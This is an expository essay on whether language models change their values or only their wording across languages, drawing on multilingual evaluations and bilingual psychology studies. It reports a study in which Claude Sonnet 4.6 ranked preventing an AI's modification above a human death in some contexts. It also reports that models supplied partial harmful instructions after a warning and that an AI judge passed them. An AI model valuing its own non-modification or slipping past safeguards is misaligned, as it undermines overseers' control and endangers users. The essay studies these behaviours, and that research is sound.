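# Telling value shifts from expressive shifts when language models switch languages

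## What happens to a model's value judgments when the language changes?

Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, can hold a conversation in dozens of languages. When people ask about marriage, religion, politics and other matters where the answer depends partly on what one values, the same model often answers differently in different languages. These differences are hard to interpret because they can arise in two ways. The model may weigh one good against another differently in the second language, which is a value shift, or it may keep the same priorities and express them in another way, which is an expressive shift.

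A small test from March 2026 shows how the difficulty arises. The experimenter took two models from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and two from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and asked each to score a list of sensitive topics from 0 to 100 according to "how important and positive they are for society." The prompt, meaning the text that a model receives and responds to, went out in four languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Each reported score was the mean of 20 samples, a sample being one complete reply. (Both companies have released newer models since.)

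Under Arabic prompts, the models generally gave lower scores to abortion, homosexuality and premarital sex, and higher scores to Islam, Christianity and religion in general. The direction was broadly similar across the models. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech stayed comparatively stable. Switching from English did not consistently make the models more conservative, since GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both gave homosexuality relatively high scores under Chinese prompts. The shifts were moderate. The average standard deviation across languages was 6.0 points for GPT-5.4, 6.9 for Opus 4.6 and 4.2 for each of the two smaller models. The difference between the large and small models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

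Suppose a model is asked how positive abortion is for society, and it gives a score of 60 in English and 45 in Arabic (the figures are invented). Several things could produce the lower score. The model may give less weight to a woman's choice in Arabic, in which case the difference should also appear elsewhere, such as when it advises someone who is pregnant or chooses between two draft laws. The Arabic phrase for "positive for society" may differ slightly in meaning from the English one. The word "society" may refer to a different society, so that the score reflects the model's estimate of what people in Arabic-speaking countries think. Or the model may use the numbers on the scale differently in the two languages.

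The stable scores are no easier to interpret. If democracy scores near the top of the scale in every language, its score has little room to move, and two scores of 90 could reflect different ideas of what democracy is. The experimenter acknowledged most of this, warning that translation never preserves meaning perfectly, that a single number oversimplifies a judgment, and that the results do not prove "any coherent language-specific latent value system". A value shift would require such a system, meaning a set of underlying priorities that differs between languages and stays consistent across questions within each one. Twenty scores per topic cannot show whether one exists.

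Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the strangest result. It scored almost everything between about 60 and 70, with little difference between languages, except in Hindi, where it refused to answer all 20 times. These refusals can't be treated as low scores because they contain no judgment of the topics. In the pre-release tests reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6, Hindi had the highest rate of refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects among the seven languages tested, but that rate was only 0.94%, compared with 0.21% in English. Weak Hindi also seems an unlikely cause, since the model scored 92.8% in Hindi and 91.7% in English on a knowledge test built around Indian languages.

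So something about this prompt in this language probably set off the refusals. Other models show other patterns. Piper (2025) put borderline questions to three chatbots in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, and the questions that drew some refusals in English generally drew none in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a 0% refusal rate for harmless requests across the same seven languages combined, at least without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own chat product.

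### How one model comes to work in many languages

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts an enormous body of text well. The text is in many languages, and a single set of weights serves all of them. From the Hindi text, the model learns grammar and vocabulary, and also what people who write in Hindi tend to discuss and how they discuss it.

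Language models have much more training text in some languages than in others. Much of this text comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, an organisation whose archive of web pages is a source for many training collections. In December 2024 it started a project to find more pages in other languages because its archive contained too much English. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), about 49.5% of websites were in English in August 2026, and W3Techs puts Hindi below 0.1%. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, counts pages instead of sites and estimates about 20% for English, 3.8% for Hindi and 3.7% for Arabic. Neither count measures training text, which developers filter and supplement in ways they mostly keep private. But by either count, a model's training text is likely to contain far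 less Hindi than English.

After pretraining alone, a model can continue text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples and ratings of the behaviour they prefer, in a stage called fine-tuning. For example, people may compare two replies and mark the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model's weights to make similar replies more likely. Most deliberate shaping of a model's values happens at this stage. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants its models to have, gives the aim as behaviour that is "safe and beneficial across all circumstances". That aim presumably applies in every language, including Hindi.

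Fine-tuning may not achieve that evenly across languages. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, point to imbalances between languages in both the training text and the objectives that developers optimise for. A preference that a model learned mainly from English examples might carry over to Arabic completely, partly, or only in the polite phrases around the answer. In *Claude's values across models and languages*, a July 2026 study of real conversations, Anthropic suggested that training for consistent values may work better in languages with plentiful data, but it did not yet know whether this explained the differences it saw.

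Labat (2026) describes two extremes. A multilingual model might behave like a polyglot who holds the same opinions in every language, or like a multitude of monolingual models that share a machine. The way developers train models allows either extreme and many mixtures of the two. For example, a model could act as a polyglot about domestic violence and as a multitude about how to bring up children.

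Testing a model in several languages is in one respect much easier than testing a person. A conversation does not alter the model's weights, and unless the surrounding software adds a memory, a new conversation contains no trace of the last. An evaluator can ask about abortion in English, then ask again in Arabic in a new conversation, and the first answer will not affect the second. However, the evaluator does have to account for randomness. At each step a model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software usually draws one of them at random, so the same prompt can yield different replies. This is why the March test took 20 samples. Piper asked each question three times in each language and found that the answers could vary substantially even then.

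Psychologists call a similar effect in people frame switching. A bilingual person's judgments or self-description can change when a language, or a symbol such as a flag, brings one of two cultures to mind. As with a model, we can't tell from the changed answers alone whether the person's values changed or only how they expressed them.

### How much the answers move

Other tests disagree with the March result about the size of the effect, partly because they asked different questions. Piper asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, in six languages, using human translators. Most answers were strikingly similar. In every language the chatbots strongly rejected the idea that a son's education matters more than a daughter's, and told a woman whose husband had hit her that it was not her fault. Piper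 attributed the liberal, secular slant of the answers to the dominance of modern English text in training. Piper's explanation for their uniformity across languages was more tentative. In a chat window, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned about the question in English and then translated its answer, and the other models may do the same.

Differences appeared when the questions were more open. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT listed good manners first in Chinese and tolerance and respect first in English. DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance and respect when asked in Chinese, which weakens the case that Chinese culture explains ChatGPT's answer. Piper concluded that people often use culture to explain what is only random variation, which is a reasonable concern with three samples per question.

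GPT-5.4 looks much steadier on a different task. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had eight models vote yes or no on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes. This does not contradict its shifting scores in March. A yes-or-no vote hides small movements, since a model whose support for a proposal drops from 70 to 62 still votes yes, and four languages from one country are a milder change than English to Arabic. Mistral's model was consistent on only 50.0% of the votes. Its share of yes votes rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, but it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. Counting those refusals as no votes lowers the 82% to about 48%, so much of the apparent political shift depends on how refusals are treated.

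Two larger studies leave little doubt that language can have an effect beyond random noise. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) built 86,400 test items from dilemmas in six languages, each pairing an action that fits a set of Chinese social values with one that conflicts with it. Models chose differently on the same dilemma when the language changed, some more than others. In *GYROval* (2026), eleven models answered the same translated items, and their scores varied more between languages than between repeated runs in one language. The ranking of the models mostly stayed the same across languages, which the study takes as a sign that the underlying value profile is largely consistent. That inference needs some care, because the ranking would also be stable if every model changed its answers by the same amount in the same direction.

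### Why an evaluator needs to know which it is

Evaluators do much of their work in English. Anthropic ran its ordinary tests of Sonnet 4.6 in seven languages, and the model handled more than 99% of harmful requests safely in each. Because recent models did so well on these tests, the company had also written a harder set, in which harmful requests were less explicit and harmless ones came with elaborate justifications, but it ran that set only in English. There are therefore no Hindi or Arabic results from the tests that best distinguish one model from another.

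There is some evidence that English results do not always carry over to other languages. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government bodies from Singapore, Japan, the UK and elsewhere tested two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable response to them only about half the time. On privacy, English did worse than several other languages. These were single runs on models well behind the current ones, so the figures are more useful as a warning than as an estimate for today's systems.

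The same exercise shows that politeness can mislead an evaluator. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a blunt no, which the annotators attributed to politeness in those cultures. In Cantonese, they sometimes steered the user towards a legal alternative without declining the request. Vij and colleagues defined the refusal rate as the share of explicit refusals, and a measure like that makes a model that declines indirectly look more compliant than it is. The more dangerous mistake is to judge a model less compliant than it is. In Malay, Telugu and several other languages, the models sometimes opened with a proper warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions anyway. The testers' automatic judge, also an AI model, often rated such replies acceptable, and its verdicts on Japanese replies differed from those of human annotators in 18.9% of cases.

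These two findings call for different fixes. If a model refuses just as firmly in Japanese as in English but more politely, the scoring guide is at fault, and retraining the model to refuse as it does in English would make it ruder without making it safer. If a model provides information in Telugu that it withholds in English, developers need to change the model, for example by adding safety training in Telugu.

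When the language changes, a model's value judgments can also change in substance or only in wording, and researchers are developing remedies for changes in substance. *Same Values, Different Languages?* describes a method for steering a model towards chosen values by altering its internal activity while it runs. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) proposes further training for models that let the language of a prompt override information about the user. For example, a user who has told the model where they live may still get an answer that assumes Spain if they write in Spanish. The paper counts only disagreements in meaning as failures, not differences in wording.

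Either remedy could remove something that speakers of the language want if it is applied to a difference in tone. Anthropic has not decided how much of the variation in its own models is desirable, partly because different languages have different conversational norms. But a Hindi speaker and an English speaker who ask whether to leave a marriage have reason to object if the model gives their safety different weight, even if it is courteous to both.

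## What separates a changed value from a changed way of expressing it?

A model gives weight to someone's safety if it will recommend giving up something else for it. Suppose a woman asks whether to leave a husband who frightens her, and leaving would mean losing some of her family's support. A model that gives her safety a lot of weight will advise her to leave even if she would lose much of that support, while one that gives it less weight will do so only if she would lose little.

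A held value is a stable pattern in how a model makes trade-offs, visible across several ways of asking and acting. If a model puts safety first on a questionnaire but not when it gives advice, it does not hold that value in this sense. An expressed value is one that a single reply states or displays, whether or not the model holds it. A value shift is a change in held values between languages, while an expressive shift affects only wording, tone, self-description or use of a rating scale.

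Researchers use the word "value" to mean either a held value or an expressed one. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a "latent and stable preference structure" behind a model's judgments, which is close to a held value. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) counts any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply, which is closer to an expressed value. Researchers using different senses could therefore disagree about whether a model's values changed, even if they agree about everything it wrote.

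The definition of a held value requires several kinds of evidence because a value is a disposition. *AI Wellbeing* quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Such a disposition covers what someone would do in many situations, so a single reply is weak evidence of it. On this account, a model can also keep the same desires but act differently because its beliefs about the situation have changed.

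### Why a score can't settle it

A questionnaire produces scores, and a score depends on more than the value behind it:

score = intercept(L) + loading(L) × value(L) + method effect(L) + error

L is the language, and value(L) is how strongly the model holds the value in that language. The loading is how many points the score rises per unit of value, and it will be low if the translated question captures the value poorly. The intercept is the score when the value is zero. An Arabic phrase for "positive for society" that implied a stricter standard than the English one would lower the intercept. The method effect comes from the test format, for example when a model tends to avoid high numbers. The error is random variation between samples.

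A value shift changes value(L), and an expressive shift changes one of the other terms. A bad translation also changes one of the other terms, but that is the evaluator's mistake, not the model's. Taking more samples reduces only the error. If single scores typically vary by 6 points, the mean of 20 varies by about 1.3, but a 15-point method effect would remain even after a million samples.

The invented scores for abortion from earlier were 60 in English and 45 in Arabic. In this example, the value is the weight the model gives to a woman's choice, from 0 to 10. At least three different changes could produce the Arabic score.

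| Invented case | Intercept | Loading | Value | Method effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 60 |
| Arabic: the model gives choice less weight | 30 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 45 |
| Arabic: the model uses lower numbers throughout | 30 | 5 | 6 | −15 | 45 |
| Arabic: the question captures the value poorly | 30 | 2.5 | 6 | 0 | 45 |

Asking more questions can separate these cases. Suppose the evaluator also asks the model to score public libraries. If the model uses lower numbers for everything in Arabic, the library score will also be 15 points lower than in English. If the model gives less weight to choice, the library score should stay the same. It should also stay the same if the abortion question captures the value poorly, so ruling out that explanation requires a better translation or a task without scores, such as choosing between two draft laws.

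Identical scores can also come from different values. If the value fell from 6 to 3 in Arabic but the model scored everything 15 points higher in that language, abortion would get 60 in both languages. Comparing raw scores is safe only under measurement invariance, which here means the intercept, loading and method effect are the same in both languages.

### What else could produce the gap

Weak ability in a language is easy to mistake for different values. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) likens a language model to an author and its assistant persona to one of the author's characters. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have made the character wrong on purpose or may not know the boiling point. Similarly, a Hindi reply that plays down a danger could come from a model that gives the danger less weight in Hindi or from one that misread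 the question. Asking the model whether it supports Hindi won't help much, because the languages a model claims to support can differ sharply from those it can write and from those in which it can do difficult tasks reliably (*Lost in the Tower of Babel*, 2026).

Refusals may have little to do with a model's priorities. Marks and colleagues suggest that training could add something like a content filter, which blocks certain outputs without changing the character. If such a filter reacted to particular Hindi words, it could explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in the March test.

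The language of a question also suggests who is probably asking, and a model might adjust its answer to that person. However, *Clash of Languages* (2026) found no detectable match between what models treat as politically neutral in 16 languages and survey data on the values of those languages' speakers.

| Cause of the gap | Term it changes | What it predicts | Test that should remove the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
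| Changed meaning in translation | Intercept or loading | A gap on some questions that varies with the translation | Use a more exact translation |
| Response style | Method effect | Similar movement on unrelated questions | Replace the scale with choices between two options, in both orders |
| Politeness or modesty | Method effect | Softer wording or lower self-ratings, but the same advice | Score only what the reply recommends |
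| Inferred audience | Method effect | Movement towards the views that the model attributes to speakers of the language | Describe the same user and place in both languages |
| Weaker competence | Loading and error | Scattered or contradictory answers, and mistakes on factual questions | Keep only questions that the model understands in both languages |
| Refusal rules | No score, or a method effect if refusals count as low scores | Abrupt refusals around particular words or topics | Analyse refusals separately and pose the same trade-off in milder words |
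| Changed trade-offs | Value | The same change across wordings, formats and tasks | None of the above |

Several causes can operate at once, so a test may shrink a gap without removing it. A value shift is whatever remains after the other explanations have failed, so the strength of the case for one depends on how well the tests could have detected those other explanations.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, preferred asking models to choose between two options because models use rating scales inconsistently. But when they showed models the same two countries in both orders, the choice stayed the same only about 80% of the time. An evaluator who used one order in English and the other in Arabic could mistake an effect of order for an effect of language.

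### Some harder cases

Suppose a user asks whether to lend most of their savings to a brother. In English, the model says no in two sentences. In Hindi, it writes a warm paragraph about family duty and then says no. The shift looks expressive because the advice is the same, but one question may not reveal a change in values, so the evaluator should lower the sum until the advice changes. If the model will recommend lending at most a tenth of the savings in English but up to a third in Hindi, it gives family duty more weight in Hindi. The original question didn't show this because the sum was large enough that the model said no in both languages.

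Suppose someone who takes a blood thinner asks about a herbal remedy for sleep. The English reply warns that some remedies interfere with blood thinners. The Hindi reply is kinder but leaves the warning out. The difference goes beyond tone, because the Hindi speaker doesn't get information they need. To find out why, the evaluator can ask in Hindi whether the remedy is dangerous. If the model doesn't know, the likely cause is a lack of competence. If it answers correctly, it could have given the warning but didn't, perhaps because warnings seemed impolite.

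A model that regularly gives up safety for politeness in Hindi, but not in English, shows a value shift rather than an expressive one, because it weighs the two differently in each language. Huang and colleagues reason similarly when they infer values from what a model chooses to include, as well as from the reasons it gives. However, one missing warning shows only the value expressed in that response. It may be random, so the evaluator should look for the same pattern with other medicines and other kinds of risk.

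A model can also reach different conclusions from one principle. Suppose a model that consistently respects local custom tells an English speaker to accept a job abroad without asking their parents, but tells a Hindi speaker to consult them first. Its priorities may be identical in both languages, because it may have assumed that the two users live in different places. Naming the user's city in the prompt tests this. If the model gives the same advice to a user in Jaipur in both languages, and the same advice to a user in Leeds in both, its values have not shifted. If it lets custom override the user's wishes in Hindi but not in English for the same city, they probably have.

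"Expressive shift" is an awkward label when the model has only guessed the user's location wrong. Its values are the same, but the user gets different advice, not just different phrasing. A Hindi speaker in Leeds could reasonably complain about getting advice meant for someone in India, and an evaluator should report such cases separately from changes in tone.

Role-play is harder to classify. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models one-sentence identities, including "You are a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes." These identities barely changed the models' answers about whether the world is good, safe or interesting. They had more effect on answers to a broader survey of worldviews, where the tax accountant identity changed the most answers, notably on moral and social questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined that role.

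The tax evader's opinions are expressed values, and it would be a mistake to attribute them to the model in general. Opinions that stay the same across roles are better evidence of held values, and so is a refusal to take a role. But a language might bring out a different character that no one asked for. If Hindi does this reliably, and the character has stable priorities, the definition counts the difference as a value shift. Hindi speakers would get those priorities whether or not they wanted a character.

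### Do models hold values at all?

All this assumes that a model has stable patterns, and Zhang and colleagues argue that it does. They asked 106 models survey-style questions, using 150,000 queries per model, and placed the answers on the same ten value dimensions as those of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. Each model's answers fluctuated around a centre. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. If models have such a centre, a change of language might move individual answers around it without moving the centre. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) offers some support for this view, since it found language-specific behaviour only on certain questions.

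I would not put much weight on the clustering, though.

A shared response style could also make models cluster, because it would push all their questionnaire answers in the same direction. To show how strongly the core influences responses, Zhang and colleagues use an emoji-prediction task, on which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often gave consistent but wrong answers. Such consistency is evidence of a stable habit, but not necessarily of a value.

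An experiment by Marks and colleagues is more persuasive because it involves no questionnaire. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to announce the result of a coin flip. If the coin landed heads, the model would solve a problem about dice, and if it landed tails, the model would help poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its underlying pretrained model typically split about evenly between the two outcomes. So the preference affected text that the model was not writing as the assistant. Still, we can infer little from a strong aversion to mass poisoning about how a model weighs family duty against independence.

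Others doubt that a model has any values apart from its context. The best evidence for this comes from Trhlik and colleagues, who had five models make choices in English while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no task at all. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model traded one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's modification above preventing one death in all but one of seven world regions, but it did so in none of them when it had no task.

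But the broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, where 1 means an identical order. The shifts were also systematic. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a set of stances, one for each context, which is a weaker claim than saying it has no stance at all. They could not tell whether the models' preferences had changed or only the models' guesses about what the user expected.

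If changing the writing task within English can more than double an exchange rate, a similar difference between English and Hindi would not be surprising. To attribute a shift to language, an evaluator needs to know how much the same model varies within each language.

*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* raises a more basic objection by arguing that models cannot have the kinds of intentions that words need to have meaning. On that view, a model that writes "safety comes first" has not asserted anything in any language. However, the paper accepts that people can gain knowledge from these outputs, and an evaluator can study patterns in a model's choices without settling whether the model means what it writes.

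Several philosophers are more willing to attribute mental states to models. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that almost all the theories it considers suggest that language agents, systems built around language models, can have beliefs and desires. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Lopez-Sola and colleagues use "belief" in a similarly modest sense, in which a model believes something insofar as treating it as a believer helps explain and predict its behaviour. The claim that a model holds a value can be understood in the same modest sense.

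It is less clear what the values would belong to. Chalmers attributes quasi-desires to a virtual entity tied to a single conversation. Marks and colleagues attribute values to the assistant character, though they are unsure whether the character explains everything the system does. If Chalmers is right, an English conversation and a Hindi one involve two different entities, and neither has changed its values. But the same trained weights produce both conversations, so a value shift can be a difference between two groups of conversations, much as opinions can differ between regions of a country.

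Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by studying only expressed values, because those are what users encounter. A user who gets bad advice in Hindi isn't helped by the model having good values underneath. Huang and colleagues took this approach and identified 3,307 distinct values in 308,210 conversations.

But such a list mixes priorities with manner. "Professionalism" appeared in 22.9% of the conversations and "clarity" in 16.6%. If professionalism were less common in Hindi, a developer could not tell from the count whether the advice was worse or merely chattier. The developer also could not tell what the model would give up for clarity in a new situation. Expressed values are enough to describe what users received, but predicting what they will receive requires some evidence about held values.

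How coherent a model's values are seems to depend on the topic. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote 100 series of seven statements, each offering more of some desirable property than the one before. Models then chose between each statement and 30 unrelated alternatives. As the statements in a series improve, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose them. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the series passed this test.

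The test is strict, because one reversal in six steps is enough to fail. If reversals were independent, a reversal in about one step in twelve would produce that average. The test is also lenient, because a model that always chooses the same side passes. Still, the differences between topics are too large to dismiss. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 passed 90% of the series about life and species but only 10% of those about religion.

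Religion was also one of the topics on which scores moved in the March test, which included GPT-5.4. The model may have no settled priorities about religion in English, so a different score in Arabic may not reflect a change in values. Before treating a gap on such a topic as a value shift, an evaluator should therefore ask the English questions in several forms and check that the answers agree.

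## How did psychologists test whether bilinguals change with their language?

Psychologists who study bilinguals can't start afresh with each test, as an evaluator can by opening a new conversation with a model. A woman who described herself in English last week remembers doing so, and she may be more practised, more tired or in a worse mood when she describes herself in Spanish. Testing different people in each language avoids that problem, but then the groups may differ. Psychologists have developed several study designs to deal with these difficulties.

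### Pictures as the cue

The experiments that introduced frame switching used pictures instead of language. In work published in 1997 and 2000, Hong and colleagues showed students in Hong Kong images of either Chinese or Western culture. Psychologists call such a cue a prime because it is meant to bring something to mind before the task. The students then explained a fish's behaviour. An internal explanation refers to the fish itself (it is leading the others), while an external one refers to its surroundings (the others are chasing it). Students who had seen Chinese pictures gave more external explanations than those who had seen Western ones.

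Hong and colleagues took the fish from an earlier study by Morris and Peng (1994). *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that students in China favoured external explanations for the movements of cartoon fish in that study, while American students favoured internal ones. The two groups did not differ when the moving objects were a circle and a rectangle. Hong and colleagues therefore knew which way the answers should shift if the pictures had an effect. Questions about fish also give students little reason to make themselves look modest or modern.

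Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 107 students in Hong Kong. They randomly assigned each student to see eight American icons, such as the flag and Abraham Lincoln, eight Chinese icons, such as a dragon and Confucius, or eight landscapes. The students then rated explanations for two fish cartoons, in what looked like an unrelated task. On a scale from 1 to 5, with higher ratings meaning more internal explanations, the averages were 3.24 after American icons, 3.07 after landscapes and 2.70 after Chinese icons. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed beforehand. Compared with landscapes, the Chinese icons shifted ratings more than the American icons did, and the gap between American icons and landscapes was small enough to be due to chance.

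The gap between the American and Chinese groups was about 1.5 standard deviations, a large difference for eight pictures to produce. On the measure Wang and colleagues use to compare experiments, their effect is 0.62, against 0.37 for Hong's 2000 experiment and 0.18 for the 1997 one. Replications more often find smaller effects than the original, so this larger one calls for some caution. Wang and colleagues did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publicly fix their predictions and analysis in advance. They also asked students to name the country each icon symbolised, which may have helped some of them guess the study's purpose.

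The effect appeared again among 272 students in mainland China, who averaged 3.33 after American icons and 2.96 after Chinese ones. It did not appear among 258 older adults born before 1978, when China began to open its economy. Their averages were 3.00 and 2.89, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues included this group because the pictures might influence even people who don't know the culture. Other researchers had found that looking at busy Japanese city scenes could temporarily change how people process information. The older adults' result suggests that people need experience of a culture before its symbols affect them. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that older people may respond less to primes in general.

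However, the icons did affect the older adults on another measure, a questionnaire about how changeable and contradictory they considered themselves. They scored 4.19 out of 7 after Chinese icons and 3.83 after landscapes, a statistically significant difference. People in East Asia tend to score higher on this questionnaire than Westerners, but the mainland students unexpectedly scored higher after American icons than after Chinese ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that American icons reminded the students of their conflicting identities. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the questionnaire's items did not correlate well with one another.

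Other attempts at cultural priming have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues describe a success by Friedman and colleagues (2012), who hung either bamboo decorations or Christmas cards on the walls, and a partial failure by Martin and Shao (2016). In the second study, cultural primes affected the explanations of people who had met their second culture later, but not those of people who had grown up in a multicultural household or emigrated when young. Martin and Shao proposed that an early mixture of cultures produces a single blended outlook, with nothing to switch between. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Hong Kong students also meet Western culture early and they did switch.

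### One language for each person

Ross, Xun and Wilson (2002) used language as the prime by randomly assigning bilingual Chinese-Canadians to describe themselves, in their own words, in English or Chinese. Two people independently rated how much each description dealt with four themes: the writer's own traits, other people, the groups the writer belonged to, and the writer's cultural background. The descriptions in Chinese contained more about other people, groups and cultural background, and less about the writer's own traits.

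Each participant wrote only once, so nobody could repeat or try to stay consistent with an earlier answer. Using two raters reduces the influence of either one's quirks. But Rodríguez-Arauz, Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues (2017), in *Hablo Inglés y Español*, point out that the design cannot show a change within any one person. A large change in a few people and a small change in everyone could produce the same difference between groups. They also object that the raters looked only for themes the researchers had chosen in advance and could have missed others.

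### The same people in both languages

Ramírez-Esparza, Gosling and colleagues (2006), in *Do bilinguals have two personalities?*, gave the same bilinguals the Big Five Inventory twice. This questionnaire scores people on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism. The researchers first compared people who spoke only English with people who spoke only Spanish. According to Mixing Memory's *Bilingualism = Multiple Personality Disorder?* (2006), a blog post about the research, this comparison involved 168,451 English speakers in the United States and 1,031 Spanish speakers in Mexico. The English speakers scored slightly higher on every trait except neuroticism, on which they scored slightly lower.

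These differences led to five predictions for bilinguals. The researchers tested them in three samples from the United States and Mexico, with 225 people in total according to Scientific American's *Two Languages, Two Minds* and 249 according to Mixing Memory. Each participant attended one session in Spanish and one in English, and in each session had an interview and then filled in the questionnaire. As predicted, the bilinguals scored higher on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness in English. Neuroticism moved in the predicted direction and openness in the opposite direction, but neither change was clearly distinguishable from chance.

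The monolingual samples protect against the common mistake of finding a difference and then picking whichever cultural stereotype fits it, but not against a bad translation. If a Spanish item is harder to agree with than its English original, people in Mexico will score lower on it, and so will bilinguals who answer in Spanish. Mixing Memory argues that the match with the predictions puts the burden of proof on anyone who blames the translation, but a bad translation would produce the same match because both groups answered the same Spanish items.

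The researchers therefore needed separate evidence about the translation. Mixing Memory reports that the differences on individual questions were minimal, which makes it unlikely that one or two badly translated questions produced the result. Jarrett (2006) reports in *Change your personality, learn a new language* that the team's own analysis ruled out translation as the cause.

The bilinguals mostly kept their positions relative to one another. In the researchers' words, "an extravert does not suddenly become an introvert as she switches languages". The correlation between people's scores in the two languages was 0.8, where 1 would mean a perfect match. If the scores follow bell curves, the chance that two randomly chosen people come in the same order in both languages is

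1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π ≈ 0.80

So about one pair in five would swap order. Some of those swaps would happen even if everyone took the questionnaire twice in the same language, because people don't answer identically each time.

A stable order is good evidence against a completely different second personality. But as with the model rankings in *GYROval*, the order would also stay the same if everyone's scores moved together, for example because Spanish led people to rate themselves lower out of modesty. Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues suspected a similar effect for agreeableness, because low scores in Spanish seemed inconsistent with the kindness and politeness that researchers associate with Mexican culture. Checking this requires a record of how bilinguals behave.

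### A counterbalanced study in detail

If everyone answers in English first, any difference in the Spanish answers could come from answering second. Rodríguez-Arauz and colleagues addressed this by varying the order, which is called counterbalancing, and took several other precautions.

The psychologists recruited people in the United States who identified as Mexican-American and bilingual. They then used a questionnaire to exclude anyone who reported less than 75% confidence in reading, hearing and speaking either language. This reduces the risk that a short or simple Spanish description reflects weak Spanish, although people can misjudge their own ability. The psychologists sent the survey to the first person in English, the next in Spanish, and so on. About a week after completing it, each participant received the survey in the other language.

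Both surveys asked participants to describe their personality for 15 minutes, and showed a timer and a large empty box. The pages differed only in language, so layout and time limits could not explain a difference in the answers. The study took place online, so participants could not react to an interviewer's accent, sex or ethnicity. The question was open-ended, so the results could not reflect a tendency to use a rating scale differently in Spanish. The week between surveys made it harder for participants to repeat their first description from memory, but also gave their moods and circumstances more time to change.

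The arithmetic of counterbalancing is simple. Let d be the effect of writing in Spanish instead of English, and s the effect of writing second instead of first:

English first: Spanish − English = d + s

Spanish first: Spanish − English = d − s

Average of the two groups = d

For example, the essays averaged about 186 words in English and 158 in Spanish, a difference of 29 words before rounding. Suppose people write 10 fewer words the second time, whatever the language. The Spanish essays would then be 39 words shorter among people who began in English and only 19 shorter among those who began in Spanish. If the two groups are the same size, the average difference is still 29 words.

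This works only if writing second has the same effect in both orders. If writing in English first changes the later Spanish essay by s₁, and writing in Spanish first changes the later English essay by s₂, the average is d + (s₁ − s₂)/2. A researcher can check for this by comparing only the first essays, which no earlier essay could have influenced. Dropouts can also upset the balance. Of the 310 people who began the study, 74 wrote an essay in only one language, 44 in English and 30 in Spanish. After further exclusions, 193 remained, 149 of them women.

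Rodríguez-Arauz and colleagues drew their themes from the participants' own words in the essays. Software listed the content words that appeared in at least 3.5% of the essays, 233 in English and 144 in Spanish, and recorded which essays contained each word. Principal components analysis, a statistical method, then found groups of words that tended to occur together. The researchers read each group and named it.

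The English essays had six themes: college experience, values, bicultural identity, existentialism, daily difficulties and sociability. The Spanish essays had five: relationships, bicultural identity, values, hobbies and *simpatía*, a Mexican ideal of warmth and courtesy reflected in words such as "honest", "affectionate" and "humble". Most themes in each language resembled those an earlier study had found among its monolingual speakers. One woman wrote in English about her dedication to school and good grades, and in Spanish about being a faithful daughter, girlfriend and friend.

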